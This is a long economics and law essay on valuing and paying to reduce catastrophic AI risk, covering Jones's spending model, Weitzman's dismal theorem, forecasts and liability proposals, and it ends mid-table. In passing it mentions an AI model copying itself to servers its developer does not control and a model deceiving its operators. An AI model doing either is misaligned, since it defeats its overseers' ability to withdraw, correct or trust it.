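The baseline result has a serious problem, because the country would pay roughly four times what the safety is worth to it. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. People in the model would pay only 0.6 years of GDP to remove all of the removable risk, and this spending removes two-thirds of it, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP.

The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones uses ten years of GDP as the unit of income when he sets the effectiveness of spending, but a single year of consumption when he sets the value of life. The calculation therefore includes the safety gained from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one. In consistent units, the value of life is about 12, not 120, and the number of years drops out of the zero-spending condition. The left side of that condition is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best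 amount to spend at Jones's baseline is zero.

A check in dollars gives the same answer. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs each person about $88,000, even when the percentage is taken from consumption of $56,000 per person, which is lower than GDP per person. This lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, so it costs about $27 million per expected death avoided, whereas Jones values a life at $10 million.

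The results are still usable for higher risks. The solution depends on risk multiplied by the value of life, so dividing either by ten has the same effect. With a ten-year period, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP for an extinction risk of 10% and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. Spending starts to be worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. The result of the short calculation also falls if the spending lasts ten years, from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year.

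The best amount would be zero in a large majority of the simulations. Jones also ran a version with risks of up to 10%, which gave a mean of 20.7%. With consistent units, that mean would be below 8.1%. The August slides use the same calibration as the draft. The opening arithmetic is unaffected because Jones does divide by the number of years there.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also argue for spending far more, but they add up a list of programs instead of solving for an ideal share. They are responding to longtermists, who care especially about humanity's long-run future. If the loss of all future generations is overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice today is worth a tiny reduction in extinction risk. Voters would never accept that, so Shulman and Thornley set future generations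 aside and apply the cost-benefit test that agencies already use.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next 100 years, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of catastrophe over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. Since the world will have fewer than 9 billion people, each person's chance of dying in such an event is at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or about 1% over a decade.

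Their package of safety measures costs less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume it reduces the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in three steps:

- 0.1 points × 5/9 × 330 million people = about 181,500 expected deaths avoided
- 181,500 × $7 million, the low end of DOT's range for 2021 = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion discounted at 7% a year for ten years = $646 billion

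The benefit is 1.6 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a better estimate of the reduction in risk is 0.5 percentage points, which would raise the ratio to about eight. Also using DOT's central value of a statistical life, $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate would raise it above 20. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package's benefit would exceed its cost even if only they were counted.

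The arithmetic is sound and most of the choices are cautious. The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and they say the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. This restates the assumption without giving evidence for it.

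Jones's effectiveness figure is also a guess, and far more pessimistic. With his baseline values, spending $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's lower figure is more than 20 times that, and their preferred figure is more than 100 times. Some of the gap arises because their package covers three dangers and they count catastrophes short of extinction. The rest comes from disagreement over whether cheap and effective safety measures are available. If they are, the first few billion dollars could be an excellent investment even though spending 15.8% of GDP would be a terrible one.

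AI safety and governance also get very little of the package, up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs. Most of the rest goes to pandemics, for which Shulman and Thornley have a second argument that doesn't depend on forecasting unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The same argument can't be made for AI because there has been no AI disaster to base it on.

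On their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it reduced the decade's risk of global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. Many people who doubt the larger numbers could accept that figure. This is a good argument for spending $1 billion a year on research, but it gives little support to Jones's $310 billion.

### From small personal risks to the death of everyone

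Both calculations use a VSL that researchers estimated mostly from risks of around 1 in 10,000 a year. The 1% risk in Jones's baseline is 100 times larger, and at that level the limit on what people can afford matters. Jones's model partly accounts for this by making each remaining dollar more valuable as people give up consumption. It also gives safety spending diminishing returns. A rough approximation that ignores the first effect and understates the second gives 40% of GDP at baseline instead of 15.8%.

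Shulman and Thornley extrapolate the VSL much less than Jones does. Their package costs about $1,200 per American and, at the lower estimate, reduces each person's risk of death over the decade by 0.055 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,800. People accept risks not much smaller than that when they take dangerous jobs.

The harder objection is that everyone would die together. Suppose each of the 10,000 people in a town faces a separate 1% risk of death. About 100 of them will die. If they instead share a single 1% risk, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. The expected number of deaths is 100 in both cases, so a calculation based on the VSL gives the same value for eliminating either risk.

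Jones (2023) concedes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that many people would not treat those two risks as equivalent, and that taking their view could justify more caution. When one person dies, their children, friends and institutions usually carry on, whereas extinction would end all of these and prevent every later generation. Wage data cannot price that difference, because no employer pays workers to accept a small chance that everyone on Earth dies. The VSL probably understates how bad extinction would be, but multiplying it by a large risk overstates what people could afford to pay.

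### How likely the experts think it is

With consistent units, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero at a 1% risk and 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk. Some published estimates of the risk are below 1% and others are above 5%. Jones cites a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the means were above 10%. The organizers ran the survey again in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods listed those results as "coming soon".

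The Forecasting Research Institute got much lower numbers from a tournament it ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, it had 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. They exchanged arguments over several months. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a forum post that uses the results, lists their forecasts of human extinction caused by AI:

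| By the year | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

For 2050, the experts' figure is more than 35 times the superforecasters'. Neither reaches the 2.4% at which spending becomes worthwhile in Jones's model, and the superforecasters' figure is too low even with his original units. The 5% in the researcher survey is high enough, but it covers a much longer period than ten years. All of these forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

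The forum post applies Shulman and Thornley's method to a less extreme event, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters gave this a 0.73% chance of happening by 2050. Removing one-hundredth of that risk would be worth $8.4 billion to the United States, or about $300 million for each year from the tournament to 2050. Using the experts' estimate of 5% instead raises the total to about $58 billion. Even the superforecasters' lower estimate could therefore justify a sizeable research program, if the research worked.

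The newest forecasts concern much smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, an average of 4% or 5% a year. These forecasts are more useful for testing the state laws, whose thresholds start at about 50 deaths, than for answering Jones's question, because a forecaster can be nearly certain of a disaster with 50 deaths and still think extinction very unlikely.

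Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, also bases a model on the VSL but starts from far smaller probabilities. He estimates the chance of "normal" AI risks, those short of existential ones, at between 0.002% and 0.006% over a century. For existential risks, he finds that a government should either prohibit the technology or leave it alone. That result depends on his equations treating every unit of protection as equally effective. Jones assumes diminishing returns, so his model can yield an intermediate level of spending.

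### When AI also saves lives

*The AI Dilemma*, an earlier paper by Jones (2024), asks what chance of extinction a society should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Suppose AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone. In one version from the 2023 working paper, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, set to 1 today. Utility is therefore 6 today and cannot exceed 7, however much consumption grows.

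The total over all future years, with discounting and a 1% yearly chance of death, is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. Society should accept the gamble if (1 − risk) × 341.7 is more than 325, which is true for risks below 4.9%. Infinite wealth would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption.

If AI also produces medical advances that halve the yearly chance of death to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, the total rises to 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29.0%. With a utility function in which extra consumption loses its value even faster, the medical advances raise the acceptable risk from 1.9% to 26.5%. Longer lives make so much difference because a person gains the same thing by avoiding death from cancer as by avoiding death in an AI disaster.

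Safety rules that slow AI down would also delay those medical advances. If everyone faces the same yearly risk of death, a one-year delay adds 0.5 percentage points to each person's chance of dying. By that measure, a precaution that cut extinction risk from 1% to 0.67% would not be worth a delay of more than about eight months. The comparison exaggerates the harm of delay, since most people who die in a given year are old and lose fewer years than the average victim of extinction would. It also ignores future generations.

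Jones gets the 29% limit by comparing AI now with no AI ever, so it is not a recommendation to accept that much risk. He notes that waiting until the technology is safer may be better than either. He also assumes that AI would bring medical benefits. If it made people richer without helping them live longer, the limit would fall back to 4.9%, and many of the AI researchers in Grace's survey put the risk above that.

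### From a spending share to a rule or a tax

A share of GDP counts everything a country gives up for safety, including research grants, slower product releases and lost output. The 4% that Americans gave up during Covid was mostly lost economic activity rather than government spending. A state AI law that costs $100 million a year would use about 0.0003% of US GDP. Even if the right share were 1%, that would not show that this law was a good use of the money, and each requirement would still need its own test.

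A result of zero is just as easy to misread, because Jones's 2025 model takes the development of AI as given and calculates only how much to spend on making it safer. If the risk of extinction were 20% and spending could not reduce it, the best safety budget would be zero. But by the reasoning in his 2024 article, the best policy might then be not to build AI at all.

Jones ends the 2025 draft by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. He told Gilson that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to keep racing whatever the others do, although all might be better off if everyone slowed down. A tax could help by raising money and by making the race more expensive, but these two aims call for different tax rates.

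Suppose chip sales are $500 billion a year and the government wants $100 billion for research. A 20% tax would raise that much if sales did not fall. To set a tax that makes buyers pay for the danger they create, the government would need to know how much a year's chips add to the risk. If they raised the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, the expected harm to 330 million Americans would be $330 billion at $10 million per life, and the tax would have to be 66%. Jones's model can't be used to calculate this second rate, because it relates risk to safety spending and not to the number of chips. A flat tax would also be the same per chip for a hospital's image-reading system as for a frontier developer's most dangerous training run.

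## Weitzman's theorem and losses without a finite average

Jones gives extinction a single value, and the break-even tests of state laws take the size of the disaster as given. In reality, a disaster could be any of a range of sizes, and the expected loss is the average over that range, weighted by probability. If the largest disasters are likely enough, that average has no finite value. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proved a related result that he called the "dismal theorem". He was writing about climate change, but his argument applies to any danger with few past cases and no obvious limit to the harm.

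### How an average becomes infinite

Suppose AI disasters start at $1 billion, and their sizes follow a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. With x in billions of dollars, the chance that a disaster costs more than x is

chance of a loss above x = 1/x^a

The number a is the tail exponent. A low exponent means a fat tail, in which extreme losses are likely enough to dominate the average. When a is above 1, the average loss is a/(a − 1) billion dollars, which is $3 billion when a is 1.5 and $21 billion when a is 1.05.

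At an exponent of 1, a disaster ten times as large is a tenth as likely. Losses between $1 billion and $10 billion then add $2.3 billion to the average, and so does each further tenfold range, such as $10 billion to $100 billion. Because these ranges continue forever, the total grows without limit.

Past losses are a poor guide to such an average. At an exponent of 1.1, the true average is $11 billion, but 63% of that comes from disasters above $100 billion, and only about one disaster in 160 is that large. A record of 50 disasters has a 73% chance of including none that large. An analyst using a record without one would typically estimate the average at about $4 billion.

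### What an insurer would charge

An insurer can still price this risk because its policy has a limit. With an exponent of 1 and a limit of $1 trillion, the three tenfold steps from $1 billion to the limit add $6.9 billion to the average payout. One disaster in 1,000 exceeds the limit and costs the insurer the full $1 trillion, which adds another $1 billion. The average insured loss is about $7.9 billion per disaster.

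| Tail exponent | Average loss | Average below the $1 trillion limit | Average above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3 billion | $2.9 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 1.1 | $11 billion | $6.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 1.05 | $21 billion | $6.8 billion | $14.2 billion |
| 1 | No finite value | $7.9 billion | No finite value |

From the top row to the bottom, the insurer's share rises less than threefold, while the total rises from $3 billion to infinity. So a premium based on the insured part is almost useless for measuring the rest, which someone else has to bear.

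The charge for capital would also far exceed the expected loss. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, the expected insured loss is $79 million a year. An insurer that held the full $1 trillion in reserve, at a cost of 5%, would have to charge another $50 billion a year. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most $20 billion of coverage, and at that limit the average insured loss is $4 billion per disaster.

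### Weitzman's two assumptions

Weitzman compares consumption today with consumption about two centuries from now. Like Jones, he assumes that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. If consumption falls to a fraction C of today's level, an extra dollar is worth 1/C^η times as much, where η measures risk aversion. This multiple grows without limit as C approaches zero. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people living on a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people living on a hundredth.

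His other assumption is that analysts have to estimate the spread of future consumption from a limited number of observations. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If analysts knew the curve's width, they could treat extreme falls as vanishingly rare. But the true width may be larger than their observations suggest, and averaging over all the possible widths turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. This looks almost the same in the middle, but the chance of an extreme fall shrinks only as a power law. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them restores the bell curve.

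Weitzman describes the result as a race between the shrinking probability of a disaster and its growing harm. Suppose the probability shrinks with the tenth power of the depth of the fall. Doubling the fall from 10 to 20 units on the logarithmic scale then makes the disaster about 1,000 times less likely but, with η = 2, makes a dollar almost 500 million times more valuable. For any finite number of observations, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, which implies that people today should give up an unlimited amount to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future.

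The average loss in dollars is finite in Weitzman's model, unlike in the Pareto example, because nobody can lose more than everything they consume. The infinity comes from the value his formula puts on the last few dollars of consumption.

### A value of a statistical life for civilization

Weitzman does not think society should spend everything it has on climate change. To get a finite answer, he sets a floor on consumption below which people die, and he derives the floor from a number that works like the value of a statistical life (VSL). He takes an individual's VSL to be about 100 times yearly consumption. He presumes the equivalent figure for civilization, or for life on Earth, is much higher, but he has no way to measure it.

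With η = 2, his equations reduce to a simple rule for the share of consumption that people would give up to remove a risk:

share = p × N/(1 + p × N)

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe and N is the VSL-like number. In Weitzman's example, N is 1,000 and the chance of a catastrophe that ends life is 0.5%, so people would pay 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. They would pay 33% if N were 100, the ordinary VSL, and 98% if N were 10,000. The formula never gives a payment larger than what people have, whereas multiplying a VSL by a large risk can.

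For small risks, the share of consumption people would give up is nearly proportional to N. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, that share is 0.1% with N = 100 and 1% with N = 1,000. Tenfold uncertainty about N therefore makes the right budget uncertain by about a factor of ten.

### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed this argument in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010). If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10^20. Nordhaus thinks this is unrealistic, since societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

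He also argues that some losses have limits. He concludes from 400,000 years of ice-core data that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C. Such a limit rules out the infinite result, but AI has no comparable record from which to derive one.

Nordhaus then estimates how fat the tail of past economic disasters is, using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The tail exponent is 4.2 for all declines of at least 15% and about 2.4 for the very worst. He calculates that with an exponent of 3, the result would be infinite only if people's risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

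That threshold is too high by 1. With an exponent of 3, the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its old level is proportional to c³, so the average value of a dollar is infinite at a risk aversion of 3. For the worst disasters, a risk aversion of 2.4 would be enough, and economists often use values between 2 and 3. The history is therefore less reassuring than Nordhaus concludes, although the estimate for the worst disasters is very uncertain and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

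Robert Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects to the utility function. He argues that an extra dollar should be worth a great deal to someone close to starvation, but not an infinite amount, and suggests the VSL or some multiple of it as the upper limit. With any such limit, the expected benefit of preventing warming is finite even if the tail is fat.

He also shows that a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. He compares two distributions of future warming that both give about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The thin-tailed one makes moderately bad outcomes more likely, with a 36% chance of exceeding 2°C against 23% for the fat-tailed one. Suppose the value of a dollar stops rising once warming reaches 5°C, where consumption in his model has fallen by 83%. By his formulas, the average value of a dollar is then 10.4 times today's with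 the thin tail and 7.9 times with the fat one. If it stops rising only at 15°C, the average is 13 times today's with the thin tail and 17 times with the fat one, so the fat tail justifies more spending.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered this kind of objection. He agrees that the infinity is easy to remove, and he had done so himself. But the result is still a large number that depends on where the analyst cuts off the tail, and nobody has good evidence for choosing that point. He adds that a policymaker who gives equal credence to a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed forecast should lean toward the fat-tailed one, because wrongly ignoring it would do so much more harm.

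Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagree about waiting. If society can see a disaster coming and change course, it has less reason to pay now. Weitzman doubts that society can do this with the climate, since about a fifth of any added carbon dioxide is still in the air after 1,000 years. Whether it can do so with AI depends on the kind of failure. A developer can withdraw a faulty model within hours, but not one that has copied itself to servers the developer doesn't control.

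Pindyck and Nordhaus are right that an infinite expected loss is no reason to spend without limit, and Weitzman is right that a finite answer may still be arbitrary. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) reaches a fairly similar conclusion, finding no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

### Why catastrophes compete for money

Pindyck notes that society faces other catastrophes too. If there were twelve, and people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid each one on its own, the total would be 120% of GDP. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) works out what to do instead of adding up these amounts.

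In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption, now and later, to avert either one, but only 60% to avert both. Suppose averting each costs 35%. Averting either one passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet society should avert only one. After paying for the first, it would give up at most 33% of what is left to avert the second, which is less than the 35% cost.

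The second catastrophe also makes the first more worth averting, because it would leave people poorer and any further loss would hurt them more. Society would pay 33% to avert a catastrophe if it were the only threat, compared with 40% when both threaten.

Choosing the best project first and then the next best can also go wrong. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. Averting the first is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while averting each of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. But the best plan is to avert only the other two.

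These effects are large only when the projects are large or very numerous. A state AI law that costs $100 million a year takes up so little of GDP that officials can safely evaluate it on its own. Jones's model, by contrast, can imply spending several percent of GDP on AI risk, yet it leaves out what the country might spend on pandemics or nuclear war. Some measures reduce two dangers at once. Safeguards that stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon also lower the risk of a pandemic, so an analyst should weigh both benefits against the cost.

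Martin and Pindyck set aside Weitzman's problem to solve the problem of competing catastrophes. They have to assume that the tails are not too fat, because otherwise welfare in their model would be infinitely bad.

### Many deaths at once

None of these results depends on people minding 10,000 deaths in one disaster more than 10,000 separate deaths. If people do mind them more, a regulator could justify a higher VSL for catastrophes, though EPA has found no consensus on such an adjustment. Jones suggests that many people would treat a shared risk of extinction as worse than separate risks. This is less convincing for a disaster that kills 10,000 people in a large country, because the survivors could carry on.

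Valuing each death in such disasters more highly would change the earlier results only modestly. If the value of each death in the 10,000-death disaster were doubled to $24 million, a $100 million law would break even by cutting the disaster's yearly probability by 0.033 percentage points instead of 0.056.

### Choosing a number for AI

The economists in this debate say very little about AI. Weitzman includes "runaway computer systems" in a list of about half a dozen possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" in passing, but neither estimates a probability or a loss. Weitzman thought climate change was more worrying than the others on his list, partly because scientists understand dangers such as asteroids better. By that standard, frontier AI is closer to climate change than to asteroids. Jones's model gives extinction a finite cost based on the VSL, which is a version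 of Weitzman's cap.

Nordhaus suggests that regulators check how much their answer depends on the rarest events. In his example, officials are deciding how far from a fault line people may build. They first ignore earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years, then only those rarer than one in 1,000 years, and so on. If the safe distance soon stops changing, the extreme cases don't matter much, but if it keeps growing, the answer depends on them.

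The same check works for an AI law. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster that costs at least $1 billion, and a law costing $100 million a year prevents one in 20 of these disasters, whatever their size. The table shows the law's yearly benefit with different caps on the loss. The middle cap, $96 quadrillion, is the value of 8 billion lives at $12 million each, and the last is 1,000 times higher to allow for future generations.

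| Largest loss counted | Tail exponent 1.5 | Tail exponent 1 | Tail exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1.5 million | $4 million | $31 million |
| $96 quadrillion | $1.5 million | $10 million | $9.8 billion |
| $96 quintillion | $1.5 million | $13 million | $310 billion |

When the exponent is 1, the average loss has no finite value without a cap, but the law still fails the test at every cap in the table. When the exponent is 0.5, the law passes if the regulator counts losses above about $10 trillion and fails otherwise.

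Forecasts of extinction support the lower exponent. At an exponent of 1, the yearly chance of a $96 quadrillion loss would be about 1 in 10 billion. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 at 0.03%, or roughly 1 in 100,000 a year. A power law that fits both that figure and the assumed 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster has an exponent of about 0.4. One curve is a crude description of everything from a large cyberattack to extinction, but a regulator who takes even the superforecasters' low estimate seriously has to choose a cap. The regulator should publish the result at several caps, as Weitzman recommends for other uncertain assumptions.

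The regulator also has to ask which disasters the law would prevent. Nordhaus points out that if no policy can stop the very worst asteroids, they should not influence the choice of policy. The same applies to AI disasters. Suppose the exponent is 0.5 and the law prevents one in 20 of the disasters below $10 trillion but none above. Its benefit is then about $50 million a year, half its cost, and no choice of cap would raise the benefit enough to cover the cost.

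## Strict liability and punitive damages for AI catastrophes

The methods so far all require someone to estimate the size and probability of an AI disaster before it happens. A liability rule moves much of that work to the developer. A company that expects to pay for whatever harm its models cause has a financial reason to estimate and reduce the danger. A court has to add up the damage only after an accident.

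Weil and Arnold (2025) compare liability to a carbon tax in their comments to a state panel, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can set a price per ton in advance. Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure how much danger a training run adds. Jones's idea of taxing chips would have the same problem. But investigators can often trace an AI accident to a particular model, while they can rarely trace a flood to one company's emissions. Liability also costs developers little if their models prove harmless, so lawmakers who disagree about the danger might still agree on liability.

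### Where ordinary liability fails

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Deciding not to build or release the model does not count as one, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, law professor Gabriel Weil's summary of his 2024 law review article. The company also holds most of the evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that liability is hard to establish because many AI labs are opaque about their testing and safety measures.

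The new state laws may help plaintiffs. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, as Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explain in Lawfare. A plaintiff could make a similar argument about a developer that broke its own published framework.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the plaintiff must still prove that the model caused the harm. TechNet (2026), a technology industry association, objects that an AI output depends on training data, fine-tuning, user instructions and much else, so it is very hard to trace an injury to a particular development decision. This difficulty is a bigger problem under negligence, because strict liability only requires tracing the injury to the model.

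Liability is harder to establish for deliberate misuse. If terrorists build a weapon with help from a chatbot and several textbooks, a court has to decide whether they would have failed without the chatbot, and whether their crime relieves the developer of responsibility. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if a terrorist group made a bioweapon with a modified version of one of its open models. He sees no plausible case against Meta if Chinese labs learn from the open model, OpenAI rushes to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI releases a system too early that causes the harm.

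The remaining gap is money. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and faces two risks:

- a 1% chance each year of a smaller accident that does $100 million of harm
- a 0.01% chance each year of a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm

The disaster accounts for $100 million a year of expected harm, but the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss from the disaster is $5 million a year. A precaution that costs $20 million a year and halves both risks would prevent about $50 million a year of expected harm. Even under strict liability, it would save the developer only $3 million a year, so the developer skips it. If the disaster were human extinction, nobody would be left to sue and the developer would owe nothing.

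### Weil's extra damages

Weil proposes making defendants pay for the risk of a disaster before it happens. When a smaller accident shows that a model could have caused far more harm, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk. Courts normally use punitive damages to punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. Weil would also apply strict liability to training and deploying such models, under an existing doctrine for uncommon activities that remain very dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care.

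In the example, the extra damages have to make up for $100 million a year of expected harm, but the developer pays them only in the 1% of years with a smaller accident. Each accident must therefore carry

0.01% × $1 trillion ÷ 1% = $10 billion

The precaution now saves the developer another $50 million a year, half of 1% of $10 billion, so it is worth the $20 million cost. The result depends heavily on how common the smaller accidents are:

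| Yearly chance of a smaller accident | Extra damages per accident |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | $100 billion |
| 0.01% | $1 trillion |

In the last two rows, the developer cannot pay the extra damages, so the original problem returns. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if developers expect few of these warning shots.

His formula, which he sets out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, divides the extra damages among plaintiffs:

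S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

One plaintiff's punitive award, S, equals N × C_P/C_T, where N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total expected loss from smaller accidents. In the example, N is $100 million, C_P is $100 million for all the victims together, and C_T is 1% of that, or $1 million. C_P/C_T is therefore 100, and the punitive awards total $10 billion.

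The last term sets higher damages for accidents whose precautions would also do more to reduce the risk of disaster. E_P measures the size of that reduction relative to the reduction in accidents. If halving the accidents also halves the disaster risk, E_P is 1, and if it cuts that risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average E_P over all smaller accidents. Suppose half of them involve a model deceiving its operators, with an E_P of 0.9, and half are simple mistakes, with an E_P of 0.1. E_A is then 0.5, so the damages are $18 billion for a deception case and $2 billion for a mistake.

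This term partly addresses the worry that developers might suppress the embarrassing small accidents and leave the large risk alone. If a developer halves the accidents without changing the disaster risk, C_T also halves and the damages in each remaining case double, so the developer saves nothing. Weil acknowledges that a developer that eliminates the small accidents altogether escapes punitive damages.

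Weil suggests that a jury could estimate C_T from the harm the model has actually done, but this shortcut would undo his proposal. In the example, it makes C_P/C_T equal to 1, and the extra damages come to $100 million instead of $10 billion. Weil's best-known illustration has the same flaw. An AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, each suffers $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Weil divides the expected $2 billion among the plaintiffs, giving each $20 million. That is right only if the harm to the trial's participants was certain. If it had a 10% chance, the total should be $20 billion.

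### Constitutional limits

Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness. Weil thinks state courts could drop that requirement, but they would have to drop it for every kind of accident, not just those involving AI, so he expects the change to come from legislation.

A statute would still have to satisfy the Due Process Clause. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected a $145 million punitive award on top of $1 million in compensation and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. The ratio is 200 to 1 in the drug trial and 100 to 1 in the developer example. A 9 to 1 cap would limit the extra damages in the developer example to $900 million. The precaution would then save the developer a total of $7.5 million a year, and the developer would again skip it.

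Weil notes that some precedents allow higher multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential harm it had considered in such cases was harm to the plaintiff, whereas Weil's extra damages are almost entirely for risks to other people. Trout, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also doubts that this use of punitive damages would survive a due process challenge. Very large awards of this kind would probably fail unless the Court changes its position.

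### Estimating the larger risk

To set the extra damages, a jury also has to make an estimate that liability seemed to avoid: how likely a disaster was and how bad it would have been, given what a reasonable developer would have known when it trained or released the model. Weil suggests that testers could list the ways a model might cause a disaster, then estimate whether it is capable of each one and how likely it would be to attempt it. He argues that a regulator has to make the same judgment with less information, because a jury knows how a particular model has failed.

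The jury would still face wide disagreement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 was more than 35 times the superforecasters'. Each side could call a witness from one of those groups, and the extra damages the two witnesses supported would differ by the same factor. The jury would also have to choose a cap on losses, which Weitzman could not settle for climate change. At $12 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $96 billion, and counting future generations would raise that with no clear limit.

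In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as they don't tend to err in one direction, since developers respond to the average award they expect. This isn't quite true of a company that can go bankrupt. Suppose juries award $1 billion in 90% of cases and $91 billion in the other 10%, for an average of $10 billion. A developer with $50 billion would pay $5.9 billion on average, so these awards deter it less than a steady $10 billion would. Trout adds that accidents related to the larger risk may be hard to find and that developers would learn little from the awards about what to fix.

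### Effects on insurance

A developer might insure against the extra damages, but with a 5% charge for capital, a single $10 billion policy in the example would cost about $600 million a year, six times the expected harm. The developer might give up a useful model because of that cost. Some states, including California and New York, generally do not let insurers pay punitive damages.

Weil told AXRP that the largest policies covered around $10 billion, although his article set the limit of insurable harm at $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and let developers raise it. If a developer showed that it could buy $100 billion of coverage, the court would treat harms below that amount as compensable and count only larger ones toward punitive damages.

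In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout prefers to cap developers' liability and make them the only party victims can sue, because insurers could then offer more cover. Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) calls for compulsory insurance for losses that insurers can pay. He concedes that the premium would not reflect the largest disasters, because they would bankrupt the insurer too.

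### What courts pay for a death

Even a developer that pays every judgment in full may pay less than a regulator thinks the deaths are worth. Posner and Sunstein (2004), in *Dollars and Death*, compared court awards with the value of a statistical life (VSL) that agencies used at the time:

| | Mean | Median |
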